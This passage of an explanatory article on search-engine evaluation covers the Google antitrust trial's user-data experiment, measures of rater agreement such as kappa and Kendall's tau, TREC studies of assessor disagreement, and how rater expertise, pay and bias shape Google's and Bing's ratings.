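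He gave two more reasons to think the measured gap was too large. About a third of the queries came from desktop computers, but raters saw all the results in the format of a phone screen, which could hide features that Microsoft had designed for desktops. Side-by-side tests described in a 2020 Google document had found the two search engines comparable on desktop. Google also had to copy Bing's results automatically to have them rated, and in one earlier comparison it had failed to give Bing the user's location. Fox replied that Google had since fixed its problems with copying Bing's pages. Oard answered that the fixes might not cover all the problems.

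The fall of 0.113 points, however, was probably an underestimate. Fox estimated that the six components accounted for about 82 percent of the effect of user data on the ranking of ordinary web links, and Oard thought this was plausible as a rough figure. IS4@5 also covers search features such as images, videos and answer boxes, but Google had not retrained Glue, the system that supplies user data for placing them.

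The position weights make this a serious problem. If search features fill the top three positions and stay the same, the web links below them carry only 0.45 of the total weight of 2.28, about a fifth. The links could become much worse and the score would barely change. Google had another version of the score that covered only web links, and Oard said using it would have given a cleaner comparison.

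As Oard described the experiment, Google reduced the user data but not the ratings. If so, both versions of the software were still tuned to the ratings, which may also have kept the score from showing some of the damage that real users would have noticed.

We don't know from this how large the errors were. When the judge asked, Oard said he doubted that the problems with the Bing comparison would cut the gap in half, but added that this was not a very helpful answer. Under cross-examination, he agreed that he had not calculated how much the copying problems affected the gap (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google may well have been clearly ahead of Bing by any fair measure. Fox's conclusion about the cause of the gap is harder to defend. He testified that he didn't know what explained the other 97 percent of it, but that it was not user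 data. The experiment couldn't rule out user data, because it left many components unchanged and started from software that engineers had spent years improving with the help of user data. The court ruled against Google in August 2024, though the case was mainly about Google's contracts with companies such as Apple, not this experiment.

Oard's point about teaching to the test applies even when a company has no competitor to compare itself with. Developers usually test a model on queries they left out of its training data, so that it can't do well just because it has already seen the answers. But new queries don't help if the raters share a bias. Suppose raters tend to overrate pages that look official. A model trained on their ratings will learn to favour such pages, and other raters with the same bias will approve of its results on new queries. The score will rise even though the results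 are no better, and no one will be able to tell this from the ratings.

To detect this, a company needs evidence that doesn't come from its raters. Oard suggested that Google and Microsoft could each measure the other's search engine, which would show how much the choice of measure mattered. Google already runs live experiments on users who have never read the rating guidelines. In a 2021 document, it also warns its engineers that the score is "an approximation of user utility" and tells them to look for real value to users, supported by other measures. Live experiments can show that users dislike a page that raters overrate, but they may miss a convincing page that is wrong, because users may click on it and be satisfied too.

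## How much raters disagree and when it matters

Two careful raters with the same guidelines often give the same result different ratings. Researchers have measured such disagreement since the 1960s, and their best-known finding is that judges who disagree about a large share of the documents usually still agree on which search engine is better. This is why many test collections use only one judge per query. But the finding depends on the judges' errors being largely unrelated to each other, and it is less reliable when two systems are nearly equal.

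### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 results as relevant or not relevant:

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not relevant | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of results on which both raters made the same decision, (20 + 60) ÷ 100 = 0.80. Overlap is the number of results both called relevant divided by the number at least one called relevant, 20 ÷ (20 + 10 + 10) = 0.50. It leaves out the 60 results that both rejected.

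Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Each rater called 30 percent of the results relevant. If they had assigned those ratings at random, both would have said "relevant" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the results and "not relevant" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent, so they would have agreed 58 percent of the time. Kappa divides their actual agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more raters.

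Raw agreement can be misleading when most documents are irrelevant and easy to reject. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates that on an average topic in TREC-4, the fourth round of TREC, the original assessor and another assessor both accepted 4.2 percent of the pooled documents and both rejected 87 percent. Their raw agreement was therefore 91 percent, but the other assessor rejected about half of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant.

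These measures compare ratings. To find out whether disagreement changes the outcome of an evaluation, researchers score the same systems with each set of judgments and compare the two rankings, usually with Kendall's tau. They take every pair of systems and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). For *n* systems, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and

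τ = (C − D) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If two adjacent systems swap places, one pair changes order and Kendall's tau is (44 − 1) ÷ 45, or 0.96. If the best and worst systems swap, 17 pairs change order and tau falls to 0.24. Researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent in practice if tau is at least 0.9, which means that at most one pair in twenty is in a different order.

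### Different judgments, similar rankings

Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton published one of the earliest studies of rater disagreement in 1968. They had both the query writers and other subject experts judge whether documents were relevant, then used each set of judgments to score three versions of a search engine. The judges disagreed about most of the documents that either of them called relevant, but the three versions always ranked in the same order. Three versions were too few to show how often the order of similar systems would change. In 1992, Robert Burgin used another collection with several sets of judgments and also found that the choice of judge made little difference to the evaluation.

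Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested the idea on many more systems. Each TREC-4 topic had one primary assessor and two secondary ones, and 14 people took part in all (NIST, *Experiment 1*). Choosing one of the three assessors for each of 48 topics gives 3^48 possible sets of judgments, so researchers using this method work with a sample. The mean tau between the resulting system rankings was 0.938 (NIST, *Consistency*). For the 33 systems that searched the full collection, this would mean that about 16 of the 528 pairs changed order.

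Voorhees also compared NIST's judgments for TREC-6 with those of a University of Waterloo team, who had judged documents while searching for them. The conditions were quite different, but the rankings were again similar. In *Assessors Agreement*, Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016) report correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 for the two comparisons.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a modern collection, the 2019 edition of TREC's Deep Learning track. It has 43 queries from Bing's logs and short passages of text in place of whole documents. The original assessors had used four grades, from non-relevant to perfectly relevant. Eight academics who study information retrieval re-judged the passages, two to a query, without seeing the original grades. Each of them judged about 1,125 passages on average. Parry and colleagues list their results beside the earlier ones:

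| Study | Scale | Overlap | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton (1968) | Relevant or not | 0.30 | not given |
| Burgin (1992) | Relevant or not | 0.49 | not given |
| Voorhees (2000) | Relevant or not | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| Parry and colleagues (2025) | Four grades | 0.15 | 0.897 |

The overlap figures are only roughly comparable. On a four-grade scale, two judges have to choose the same grade to agree, which is harder than both saying "relevant". When Parry and colleagues reduced the four grades to two, overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. Overlap also depends on which documents are re-judged. Voorhees's secondary assessors had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the primary assessor on the TREC-4 documents they re-judged. But they re-judged about 91 percent of the documents the primary assessor had accepted and only 14 percent of those the primary assessor had rejected, so they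 had few chances to accept a rejected document. For the whole pool, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* puts the overlaps at 0.30 and 0.35.

The tau figures are steadier. NIST found much the same in a test of question-answering systems at TREC-8, where three judges assessed the answers. Rankings based on a single judge per question had a mean tau of 0.963 with each other and 0.956 with the ranking from adjudicated judgments, in which NIST had settled the judges' differences to produce gold labels (NIST, *Compute Correlation among Rankings*). Using three judges and an adjudicator instead of one judge per question would have changed the order of about 18 pairs of systems.

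However, a fairly high tau does not prove that the judgments are good. Palotti and colleagues replaced the judgments in a collection of health queries with random ones, and the resulting system rankings had a mean tau of 0.32 to 0.60 with the originals, depending on how they scored the systems. One likely reason is that evaluators usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a system that returns many of them does badly whatever the labels are. Values near 0.9 are well above what random judgments produced, but a value of 0.6 may be very weak evidence that the judges did well.

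### Why averaging works, and when it doesn't

Rankings of search systems change little when judges disagree, partly because the same judges assess every system. A strict judge lowers all the scores, often without changing their order. In the study by Parry and colleagues, systems generally scored lower under the new judgments than under the original ones, but most of the ranking stayed the same. Disagreements also tend to involve borderline documents, as Lesk and Salton found, and these affect a system's score less than the clearly relevant documents near the top of a good results list.

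The other reason is that independent errors tend to cancel out over many queries. Suppose System A is truly 2 points better than System B on a 100-point scale. On a single query, rating errors typically shift the measured difference by 20 points in either direction, so one query is almost useless for telling which system is better. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average over *n* queries is 20 ÷ √*n*, which is 2 points with 100 queries and 0.2 points with 10,000.

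Now suppose all the raters share a bias towards official-looking pages, and System B returns more of them. This bias gives B an extra 3 points on average. The expected result is now that A is 1 point worse, and adding queries only makes the wrong answer look more certain. With invented numbers and normally distributed errors, these are the chances of choosing the worse system:

| Queries | Typical random error | Wrong choice, independent errors only | Wrong choice, with shared bias |
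|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 points | 31% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 16% | 69% |
| 400 | 1.0 point | 2% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | almost 0% | almost 100% |

A bias that raters share distorts a comparison between two systems only if it helps one more than the other. This happens when one system returns more of what the raters overrate, which is a risk when a system is tuned to score well with them. The number of raters matters as well as the number of queries, because if one person rates 400 queries, that person's habits affect all 400 and the errors are not independent.

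Raters who share a bias agree with each other, so even a kappa of 0.9 would be compatible with the last column of the table.

Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied systematic errors by simulating assessors who made large errors of particular kinds. They used TREC's Million Query track, which had many queries and relatively few judgments for each. Average scores changed little, but the rankings of systems could change a great deal, so an evaluation can produce believable averages and still rank the wrong system first. Parry and colleagues found almost the reverse, with lower scores but a mostly unchanged order of systems.

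Conservative assessors, who accepted too few documents, left the rankings stable, while liberal ones, who accepted too many, disrupted them. This is probably because most documents in a typical pool are irrelevant. If 80 of 1,000 documents are relevant, a conservative assessor who misses half of them still has a list of 40 good documents. A liberal assessor who finds all 80 but also accepts a tenth of the others adds 92 bad ones, so more than half of the list is wrong, and systems get credit for returning those bad documents.

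Raters can also share errors because they read the task in the same way. Palotti and colleagues studied health queries that each came with a description of a patient's condition. Paid medical students judged whether a page would help with that condition, while unpaid students tended to judge whether it matched the words of the query. Exchanging judgments among the paid students gave tau values of 0.90 to 0.96, but substituting the unpaid students' judgments gave only 0.64 to 0.81. This difference is probably exaggerated, because the first comparison left most of the data unchanged. Only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid judges, while the second comparison replaced the judgments for all 44 queries it covered.

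### Close systems and new kinds of system

Tau gives equal weight to every pair of systems. In a TREC evaluation, many pairs consist of a strong system and a weak one, which almost any judge would put in the right order. A search company usually compares two versions of its own software, whose scores may differ by a fraction of a point. A tau of 0.9 across dozens of research systems is therefore weak evidence that a different group of raters would favor the same version.

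Parry and colleagues also found that some pairs of systems often changed order when the judges changed, even though their scores were far apart. They drew 10,000 combinations of judges and counted how often each pair changed order. The pairs with both large score gaps and frequent changes tended to consist of a ranker built on a large language model and one built on a smaller neural network. The overall tau did not reflect this because the older systems mostly kept their ranks.

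Some systems fell in the ranking when the new judges replaced the original ones. Rankers based on OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped significantly when they reordered results from BM25, an older method that matches keywords, but they were more stable when they started from better results. Parry and colleagues worry that developers have fitted their systems to the original assessors' opinions. This can happen even if developers never train on the test itself. The collection is widely used, with 32 papers citing it at two conferences in 2024, and developers tend to copy or learn from whatever has scored well on it before.

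The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Parry and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o rankers' fall mainly to the model's sensitivity to the order in which it receives the results. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on larger models' rankings, often rose under the new judgments, though it might seem likely to overfit.

Parry and colleagues also warn that a test collection can expire once systems score high enough on it. They averaged the new judges' grades to produce a ranking for each query, as if the judges were a search engine, and scored it against the original judgments. They used nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for putting the most relevant ones first. The judges' ranking scored only 0.81, and the best systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80 when given a good set of results to reorder. A system that scored 0.90 would agree with the original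 assessors far better than other competent people do, and it might have learned those assessors' preferences without becoming more useful to anyone else.

The ceiling of 0.81 is approximate, with a margin of about 0.05 either way. It falls to 0.76 if each passage gets the lowest grade that any new judge gave it. The systems still found fewer of the relevant passages overall than people did.

### Grades and side-by-side judgments

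Raters disagree more as the scale gets finer. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, had six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages rate results for 51 queries on a five-point scale. For each grade, they calculated how often another assessor gave the same one:

| Grade | Same grade from another assessor |
|---|---|
| Bad | 58% |
| Fair | 33% |
| Good | 29% |
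| Excellent | 54% |
| Perfect | 58% |

Overall, two assessors gave the same grade about 43 percent of the time and were within one grade of each other about 86 percent of the time. They could usually tell a good page from a bad one but had trouble with the distinctions in between.

*Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX* (Pehcevski, Thom and Vercoustre) found a similar pattern on a ten-point scale for rating parts of scientific articles. It compared one assessor with roughly 50 users on each of two topics, and only the two ends of the scale seemed to mean the same thing to both. But studies conflict on how reliable the top grade is. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) reports particularly strong disagreement about that grade, but cites an earlier study in which people agreed better on highly relevant documents than on marginal ones.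 In a pilot for the 2025 study, the new judges gave the highest grade to 12 percent of passages, while the original assessors gave it to 1.5 percent. The new judges said they were unsure what separated a relevant passage from a highly relevant one.

Raters who disagree about grades can still produce similar rankings of systems, as the tau of 0.897 on a four-grade scale shows. The ranking is more at risk when an evaluation depends on one rare grade. Voorhees later found that evaluations counting only highly relevant documents were unstable because there were so few of them. Google's Fully Meets rating is rare by design, so an evaluation that counted only those results could be unstable too.

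Assessors can instead judge which of two results is better. Carterette and colleagues tried this with the same assessors and queries. When one assessor preferred a page, another agreed about 76 percent of the time. They also inferred preferences from the five-point grades, counting the page with the higher grade as preferred and breaking ties at random. Assessors agreed on these inferred preferences about 66 percent of the time.

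The size of this advantage depends on how often assessors would have agreed if forced to choose between two pages with equal grades. If they had agreed more than about 80 percent of the time, grades would have had the advantage. Such high agreement on near-equal pages seems unlikely, but the study didn't measure it. An earlier experiment by Robert Katter had found grades more reliable than comparisons. Assessors in the Microsoft study could also say that one page was "definitely" better, but another assessor gave the same verdict no more than a quarter of the time. Comparisons therefore seem to show the direction of a preference better than its strength.

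Assessors took a median of 2.9 seconds to make a comparison and 6.3 to give a grade. Comparisons were still faster when the assessor was seeing a page for the first time. But 15 results make 105 possible pairs. Carterette and colleagues reduced the number by setting aside pages that an assessor had called Bad and by inferring some preferences from others. If an assessor preferred page X to Y and Y to Z, the same assessor preferred X to Z in over 99 percent of cases. This left about 40 comparisons for 15 results, which would take just under two minutes, while 15 grades would take about a minute and a half. Comparisons therefore needn't take much longer than grades, at least for short lists.

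The experiment supports Oard's point that people compare more reliably than they score, but it doesn't show how well Google's raters agree, because it compared individual pages and Google's side-by-side tests compare whole sets of results. Demeester and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Gabriella Kazai and others, whose results suggest that seeing two pages together makes judges more aware of what a query might mean. If so, side-by-side tests may reduce disagreement about the searcher's intent as well as about the scale.

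### Mistakes and differences in need

Some disagreement is plain error. In a TREC track on searching legal documents, participants could appeal judgments they thought were wrong. Grossman and Cormack analysed the appeals and concluded that most errors were clear failures to follow the detailed guidelines. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* points out that participants appealed only when they felt sure of their case, so the sample contained few debatable judgments. The paper also cites a finding that more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors. A longer rubric therefore may not improve ratings, even when the errors come from not following it.

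Other disagreements have no right answer. Parry and colleagues asked their judges to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined a searcher who had a sibling with cerebral palsy and wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a searcher with medical knowledge who needed the specific types, and rejected almost every passage. Fleiss' kappa for this query was 0.06, barely better than chance, although both judges applied their own interpretation sensibly.

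Judges who agree on the intent can still differ on how much a passage must say to get credit. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both judges wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city. One also gave partial credit to passages that only said the airport was near Paris, while the other gave partial credit for details such as the cost of the journey. Their kappa was 0.08. For "do goldfish grow", some judges rejected passages that answered the question but called the fish "it" or "they", because the passage alone didn't make its subject clear. A single rule in the rubric could settle the goldfish case, but any rule that settled the dysarthria case would have to favor one kind of searcher over another.

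A company can reduce rater error with training, audits and more ratings per result, but when raters disagree because users want different things, extra ratings only measure the disagreement more precisely. The query "norton pub", for example, can mean a publisher or a pub. If six raters in ten have the publisher in mind, a majority vote makes the pub's page look useless, although a large minority wants it. An average rating partly reflects that minority's needs, but a mediocre page that everyone finds slightly helpful could get the same average.

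Demeester and colleagues propose using rater disagreement to estimate how likely a random user is to find a result relevant, given the grade that one rater gave it. The estimate comes from a sample of results that two raters graded independently. Suppose that when one rater gives the top grade, another considers the result relevant 70 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the middle grade and 10 percent for the bottom. An evaluation can then count the three grades as 0.70, 0.45 and 0.10 instead of using arbitrary values such as 1, 0.5 and 0. Microsoft had a similar aim in its 2012 guideline, which defined each grade by a share of searchers, but its judges had to guess the share.

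The method works only if raters can put themselves in users' position, at least on average. It also assumes that raters differ from each other about as much as they differ from users, which may not be true of people who have all studied the same manual. In the 2025 study, the new judges agreed with each other much more than with the original assessors. On a two-grade scale, the new judges' overlap was 0.71 to 0.89, but below 0.5 when the original assessors were included. The new judges had the same profession and received the same instructions, so they may have shared assumptions that the original assessors didn't.

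This is also a reason to be wary of using a rubric to force agreement. NIST's *Assessor Opinions*, from the question-answering evaluation, objects that a finished system will have users who don't care about the assessors' guidelines. Enforcing a rule removes error if the rule matches what users want, but a wrong rule makes careful raters repeat the same mistake. Their agreement then rises, while an error that might have averaged out becomes a shared bias.

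## Rater expertise, pay and scale

Raters can share a bias because none of them knows the subject. They may all favour the page that repeats the query's words most often, for example, and hiring more of them won't cancel the error. Specialists could do better, but they cost more and each covers only a few subjects, while a search company needs ratings on everything people look for, in dozens of languages. Google and Microsoft have relied on large workforces of non-specialists, and try to make up for missing knowledge with training, checks and long instructions.

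In *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments*, Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008) compared such generalists with experts on queries about programming and biomedicine. The generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings. They disagreed more about what the queries meant, and often seemed to give up and look for matching keywords. Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2012), reviewing the study in *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, note that generalists became more accurate when an expert described what the searcher wanted. TREC's narratives served much the same purpose. An expert has to write only one description per query, and generalists can then rate all the results.

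### Query writers, experts and outsiders

The best-known experiment on rater expertise is by Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*. They compared three classes of judge. "Gold" judges had written the query and were experts in the search task, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't written it, and "bronze" judges were neither. (These are people, not the gold labels that companies use to check raters.)

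The data came from TREC's 2007 Enterprise track, where the task was to find key documents for an overview of a subject. The bronze judges that year came from the research groups taking part. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (2008), which covers the following year's track, describes the role of science communicators, who write the public web pages of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

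Agreement between the three classes was low. How much this affected the ranking of search systems depended on who replaced the query writers. Palotti and colleagues report Kendall's tau for two ways of scoring the systems, and the last column converts it into pairs of systems, assuming no ties:

| Replacement for the query writers | Tau, first score (infAP) | Tau, second score (infNDCG) | Pairs that change order |
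|---|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2–3% |
| Outsiders | 0.73 | 0.66 | 14–17% |

Other experts were therefore good substitutes. Outsiders changed the ranking far more than Voorhees had found when she exchanged one NIST assessor for another.

The paper has two published abstracts, which differ on how serious this is. In the one on Microsoft's site, outsiders "may not be able to substitute" for experts. In the one on NIST's site, listed under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), *Relevance assessment*, outsiders "may be able to substitute", with some caution. Either conclusion could be right, depending on the use. As Clough and colleagues summarise the results, outsiders could tell good systems from bad ones but had trouble distinguishing the best systems from each other. A search company testing small changes to a good search engine usually has to make the second, harder kind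 of comparison.

*Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2017) re-examined the data for the track's two top-ranked entries. Among the documents that the experts had re-judged, outsiders recognised only 17 of the 38 relevant ones from one entry and 14 of the 50 from the other. Missing most of the relevant documents is a serious failure, although the re-judged documents probably weren't typical of the entries' top results. Outsiders had judged about a fifth of them relevant, compared with more than half of the top 20.

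Clough and colleagues found a similar limit at the UK National Archives. An employee with history degrees and 73 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged two search engines on 48 popular queries. The expert considered 81 percent of the first engine's top ten results relevant, compared with 51 percent for the second. The workers considered 77 and 63 percent relevant, so they also favored the first engine, but by less than half the margin. When asked how satisfied they would be with the results, the workers gave the two engines almost the same score, while the expert clearly preferred the first. Because the study had only one expert, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's habits.

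Knowledge may matter less than these comparisons suggest, because experts often differ from outsiders in other ways. In the health study by Palotti and colleagues, the paid medical students earned €20 an hour. The unpaid ones judged pages as a class exercise, under strict time limits and without training in the task. Laypeople from the researchers' own laboratories had training and no time limit, but no medical education. Rankings based on the laypeople's judgments had tau correlations of 0.67 to 0.75 with the paid students' rankings, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for the unpaid students. Despite their medical education, the untrained, time-limited students therefore agreed with the paid students little more than the laypeople did.

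For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote the queries for a new collection themselves, judged more than 10,000 query-document pairs, and had two outsiders judge each pair as well. The outsiders' motivation or training seemed to matter more than whether a judge had written the query.

### What Google's raters miss

In the Google antitrust trial, Oard showed the court some internal Google notes from 2018 and 2021 about the company's raters. According to the notes, raters "may not understand technical queries" and can't accurately judge how popular something is. They also undervalue fresh results, because they pay too little attention to freshness or don't know what was happening when someone typed the query. Oard selected these remarks to support the government's case, so they aren't Google's overall assessment of its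 raters. But Google's staff wrote them for colleagues and had little reason to exaggerate.

Hiring experts would help only with technical queries. A software engineer can tell whether a page fixes a programming error, but may not know any better than other raters which of two songs is more popular. Google can measure popularity from clicks. Judging freshness depends mostly on when the rater sees the query, so rating faster would help more than hiring better-qualified raters.

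Google has also tested what happens when raters judge their own searches. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked paid raters in the United States to submit queries from their own search histories, and collected 23,530. They then showed each query's owner and five other raters two lists of ten results, without saying whose query it was. In five experiments, they made one list worse on purpose, usually by moving up results that Google had ranked lower. The table gives the number of raters needed to show, with statistical significance, that the better list was better:

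| How they made the worse list | Owners needed | Others needed |
|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 in place of 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved to places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 inserted among results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

Owners did at least as well in every case, but the two largest savings, 41 and 44 percent, may be too high. In both of those experiments, the better list was Google's top ten, which the owner might have seen before. Chouldechova and Mease designed the first experiment to rule out any effect of remembering the results, and the saving there was 21 percent. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because owners had no advantage in the third experiment, where the better list was also Google's top ten.

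The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Ordinary raters had disliked it, but results from live experiments were fairly neutral. The owners were also neutral, so the raters probably disliked the change because they didn't know what the searchers wanted. This is a single case, and Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal what the change was.

Google can't easily replace its raters with the people who wrote the queries, because it has no practical way to find those people from its logs and ask them for ratings. Raters can submit their own queries, but those raters eventually leave, and the queries they choose aren't representative. The submitted queries had about half as many spelling mistakes as ordinary ones.

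### Checking thousands of raters

With so many raters, a company can't have an expert review every rating, so it checks samples. Microsoft's system works roughly like other large labelling platforms. After the qualifying test, it mixes in items that already have gold labels and counts how often the rater gives the expected answer. It also gives some items to several raters and compares their answers. According to Thomas and colleagues, the staff in charge of a task can set a minimum score on either check, and raters who fall below it may lose access to the task temporarily or permanently.

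Checking raters against gold labels works better when each rater is tested on more of them. Suppose a careful rater matches 85 percent of gold labels, a careless one matches 65 percent, and the company removes anyone below 75 percent. With 20 gold labels each, the company would remove about 7 percent of the careful raters and keep 25 percent of the careless ones. With 100 each, it would remove fewer than 1 percent of the careful raters and keep about 2 percent of the careless ones. But an expert has to produce each gold label, and raters spend paid time on items whose answers the company already has.

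Gold labels also contain mistakes. Sakai and colleagues re-examined documents that they had judged irrelevant to queries they wrote, but that outsiders had judged relevant, and decided that almost half were relevant. A company that used their original labels to check raters would have penalised some raters for correct answers. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that staff who write gold labels may also know their own task so well that they set the standard too high for newcomers.

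Comparing raters with their peers is cheaper but can give knowledgeable raters worse marks. If nine generalists accept a programming page because it contains the right keywords, and the one programmer among them rejects it because the code doesn't work, the programmer gets the bad mark. Peer comparison works better for finding raters who are careless or confused.

A company can also use gold labels to correct a score for its raters' mistakes. Goldberg and colleagues did this at eBay, where three raters voted on each result and an in-house expert re-judged 143 of the decisions. The raters had accepted 73 percent of the results that the expert considered relevant, and 20 percent of those the expert considered irrelevant. If *r* is the share of results that raters accept, then

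true share of relevant results = (*r* − 0.20) ÷ (0.73 − 0.20)

The raters accepted 62.6 percent of eBay's top three results as relevant, and correcting for rater error raises that estimate to about 80 percent. Ten days later they accepted 63.9 percent, or about 83 percent after correction. The raw increase was statistically significant but the corrected one was not, and Goldberg and colleagues called the improvement illusory.

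The study used the same 143 decisions to correct the scores for both dates, so an error in them would shift both scores in the same direction and couldn't create a rise on its own. The rise would not be real if the raters had become more generous between the two dates. This is possible, since eBay's contractor may have used different people, but the study didn't check the two dates separately.

Another way to use scarce experts is to send them only the cases that generalists are likely to get wrong. *Mix and Match* (2018) looks for signs of such cases in the grade a document received, its position in the ranking and the topic. Disagreement among the generalists is another sign. At the National Archives, the more the workers differed on a query, the further their average tended to be from the expert's score. Disagreement won't reveal cases where the generalists all make the same mistake.

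### Biases in Bing's ratings

Even trained and audited raters have biases that have nothing to do with the pages. Thomas and colleagues measured several of them in Microsoft's routine data:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.8 to +2.7 points out of 100 |
| Day of the week | −1.0 to +1.2 points |
| Each hour of work without a long break | +1.1 points |
| Each earlier encounter with the same website | +0.5 points |
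| Position on the left in a side-by-side test | About 2% more preferences |
| Each extra type of task in a day | 0.3% less agreement with gold labels |

Raters were strictest between about 2 and 6 a.m. and most generous later in the morning and in the early afternoon. The pattern remained after accounting for different people working at different hours. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so the time of rating could decide which one scores higher.

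This can happen by accident if a company rates the old version's results first and later rates the new results a change introduces. Google's reuse of stored ratings carries the same risk.

The first rating of a session also influenced the next ones. Raters who started with "perfect" were 47 percent more likely than usual to give that grade again in the same session, though it was still uncommon. The first rating's influence wore off after about ten more ratings.

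In side-by-side tests, novices were much more biased towards the left than experienced raters. Microsoft showed 1,000 untrained workers two copies of a results page, one with a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32 percent preferred it, and 21 percent did when it was on the right, a relative increase of about half for the left position. The 2 percent in the table comes from experienced raters, but they judged ordinary pages, so training may not explain the whole difference.

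Differences between individual raters were often larger than any of these effects. In one analysis, the middle half of raters spanned 13 points in how generously they scored. Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of TREC judgments in which assessors changed their label 15 to 24 percent of the time when they saw a nearly identical document again.

To keep such biases from favouring one version of a search engine, Thomas and colleagues recommend rating both versions' results at the same time, showing each version equally often on the left, and having raters rejudge some documents later to detect changes.

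Rater bias can appear without warning. The score for part of Bing normally changed by about 0.1 points a day, but in April 2021 it changed by about 1.5 points almost overnight. Microsoft found nothing in the software or the workload to explain the change, and the score returned to normal with new ratings. The change came mostly from raters in a few countries where a major religious festival had just begun. Thomas and colleagues suspect that fasting and disrupted routines affected the ratings, but couldn't confirm it.

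### Pay and time

The National Archives experiment shows why companies are tempted to accept weaker judgments. The expert took about three hours and cost $106. The Mechanical Turk workers judged nearly everything ten times for $43, including fees. They earned four cents for each list of ten results, which came to less than a dollar an hour over 45 hours of work.

Workers paid by the piece can earn more only by working faster. Clough and colleagues threw out 91 lists from one worker who had finished unusually quickly and given every document the same grade. Ten people did about 80 percent of the work, so the results depended on the grading habits of far fewer people than the number of workers suggests.

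In its study of page quality, Microsoft paid raters by the hour, which gave them little reason to rush. They still spent less time on each rating as a session went on. Their scores also drifted upwards and became more alike, so Thomas and colleagues think that tired raters were assuming pages were adequate instead of checking, not simply becoming more skilled.

Microsoft's platform has almost 3,000 types of task, and most of its raters have an incentive to do as much work as they can without getting blocked. More than half of the raters worked on at least two types within any twelve minutes, perhaps to avoid waiting for new items to load. Those who took on more types tended to be less accurate, but this doesn't prove that switching caused the errors, since raters may also switch because they are doing badly.

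Time pressure probably matters most where a rubric requires research. A rater can compare two short passages in seconds, but looking up a site's owner, its reviews and the expert consensus on its topic takes much longer. If the allotted time is too short, the rater has to skip steps or do unpaid work. Turnover is also a problem, because every new Google rater has to learn the long manual from scratch.

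### Reputation in place of knowledge

Google's guidelines address the shortage of experts by having raters find out what experts think. A rater who can't tell whether an article about heart drugs is accurate can still discover that cardiologists respect the hospital that published it. Many generalists can do this in many languages, and the method works well against frauds such as the jungle gym shop.

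Reputation research works less well for individual pages, because a reputation usually belongs to a site or an author. A respected site may have an outdated or incorrect article. A programmer's blog post about a rare error may be the best page on the subject, though nobody has reviewed the blog. Google tells raters not to mark down small sites for a lack of reviews, which is fair, but it leaves them to judge the content without the knowledge to do so. Raters also need some knowledge of a field to recognise its real experts. Reputation research may add to an existing bias, since Bing's raters gave higher scores to sites they had seen before.

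A good reputation doesn't show that a page answers the query, either. In the health study, people saw images or videos of a medical condition and typed what they might search for. One query for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a serious infection, was "39 degree and chicken pox". A leading hospital's page on chickenpox would match those words and pass any reputation check, but it would be about the wrong disease. The medical students could notice this because they had a description of the case. A search rater sees only the query, so even a doctor doing the rating might rate the chickenpox page highly.

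## How the meaning of a rating changes over time

A High rating from 2019 and a High rating from 2025 may not mean the same thing, even if the page is identical and the same careful person gave both. This is guideline drift, a change over time in what a rating means, whether or not the written rule has changed. It can happen because the company revises the text or because raters' habits shift while the text stays the same. The web and its users also change, so an old rule or example can start to mislead raters. Any of these changes can raise or lower a search engine's score even if the search engine itself hasn't changed.

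### Revisions to the text

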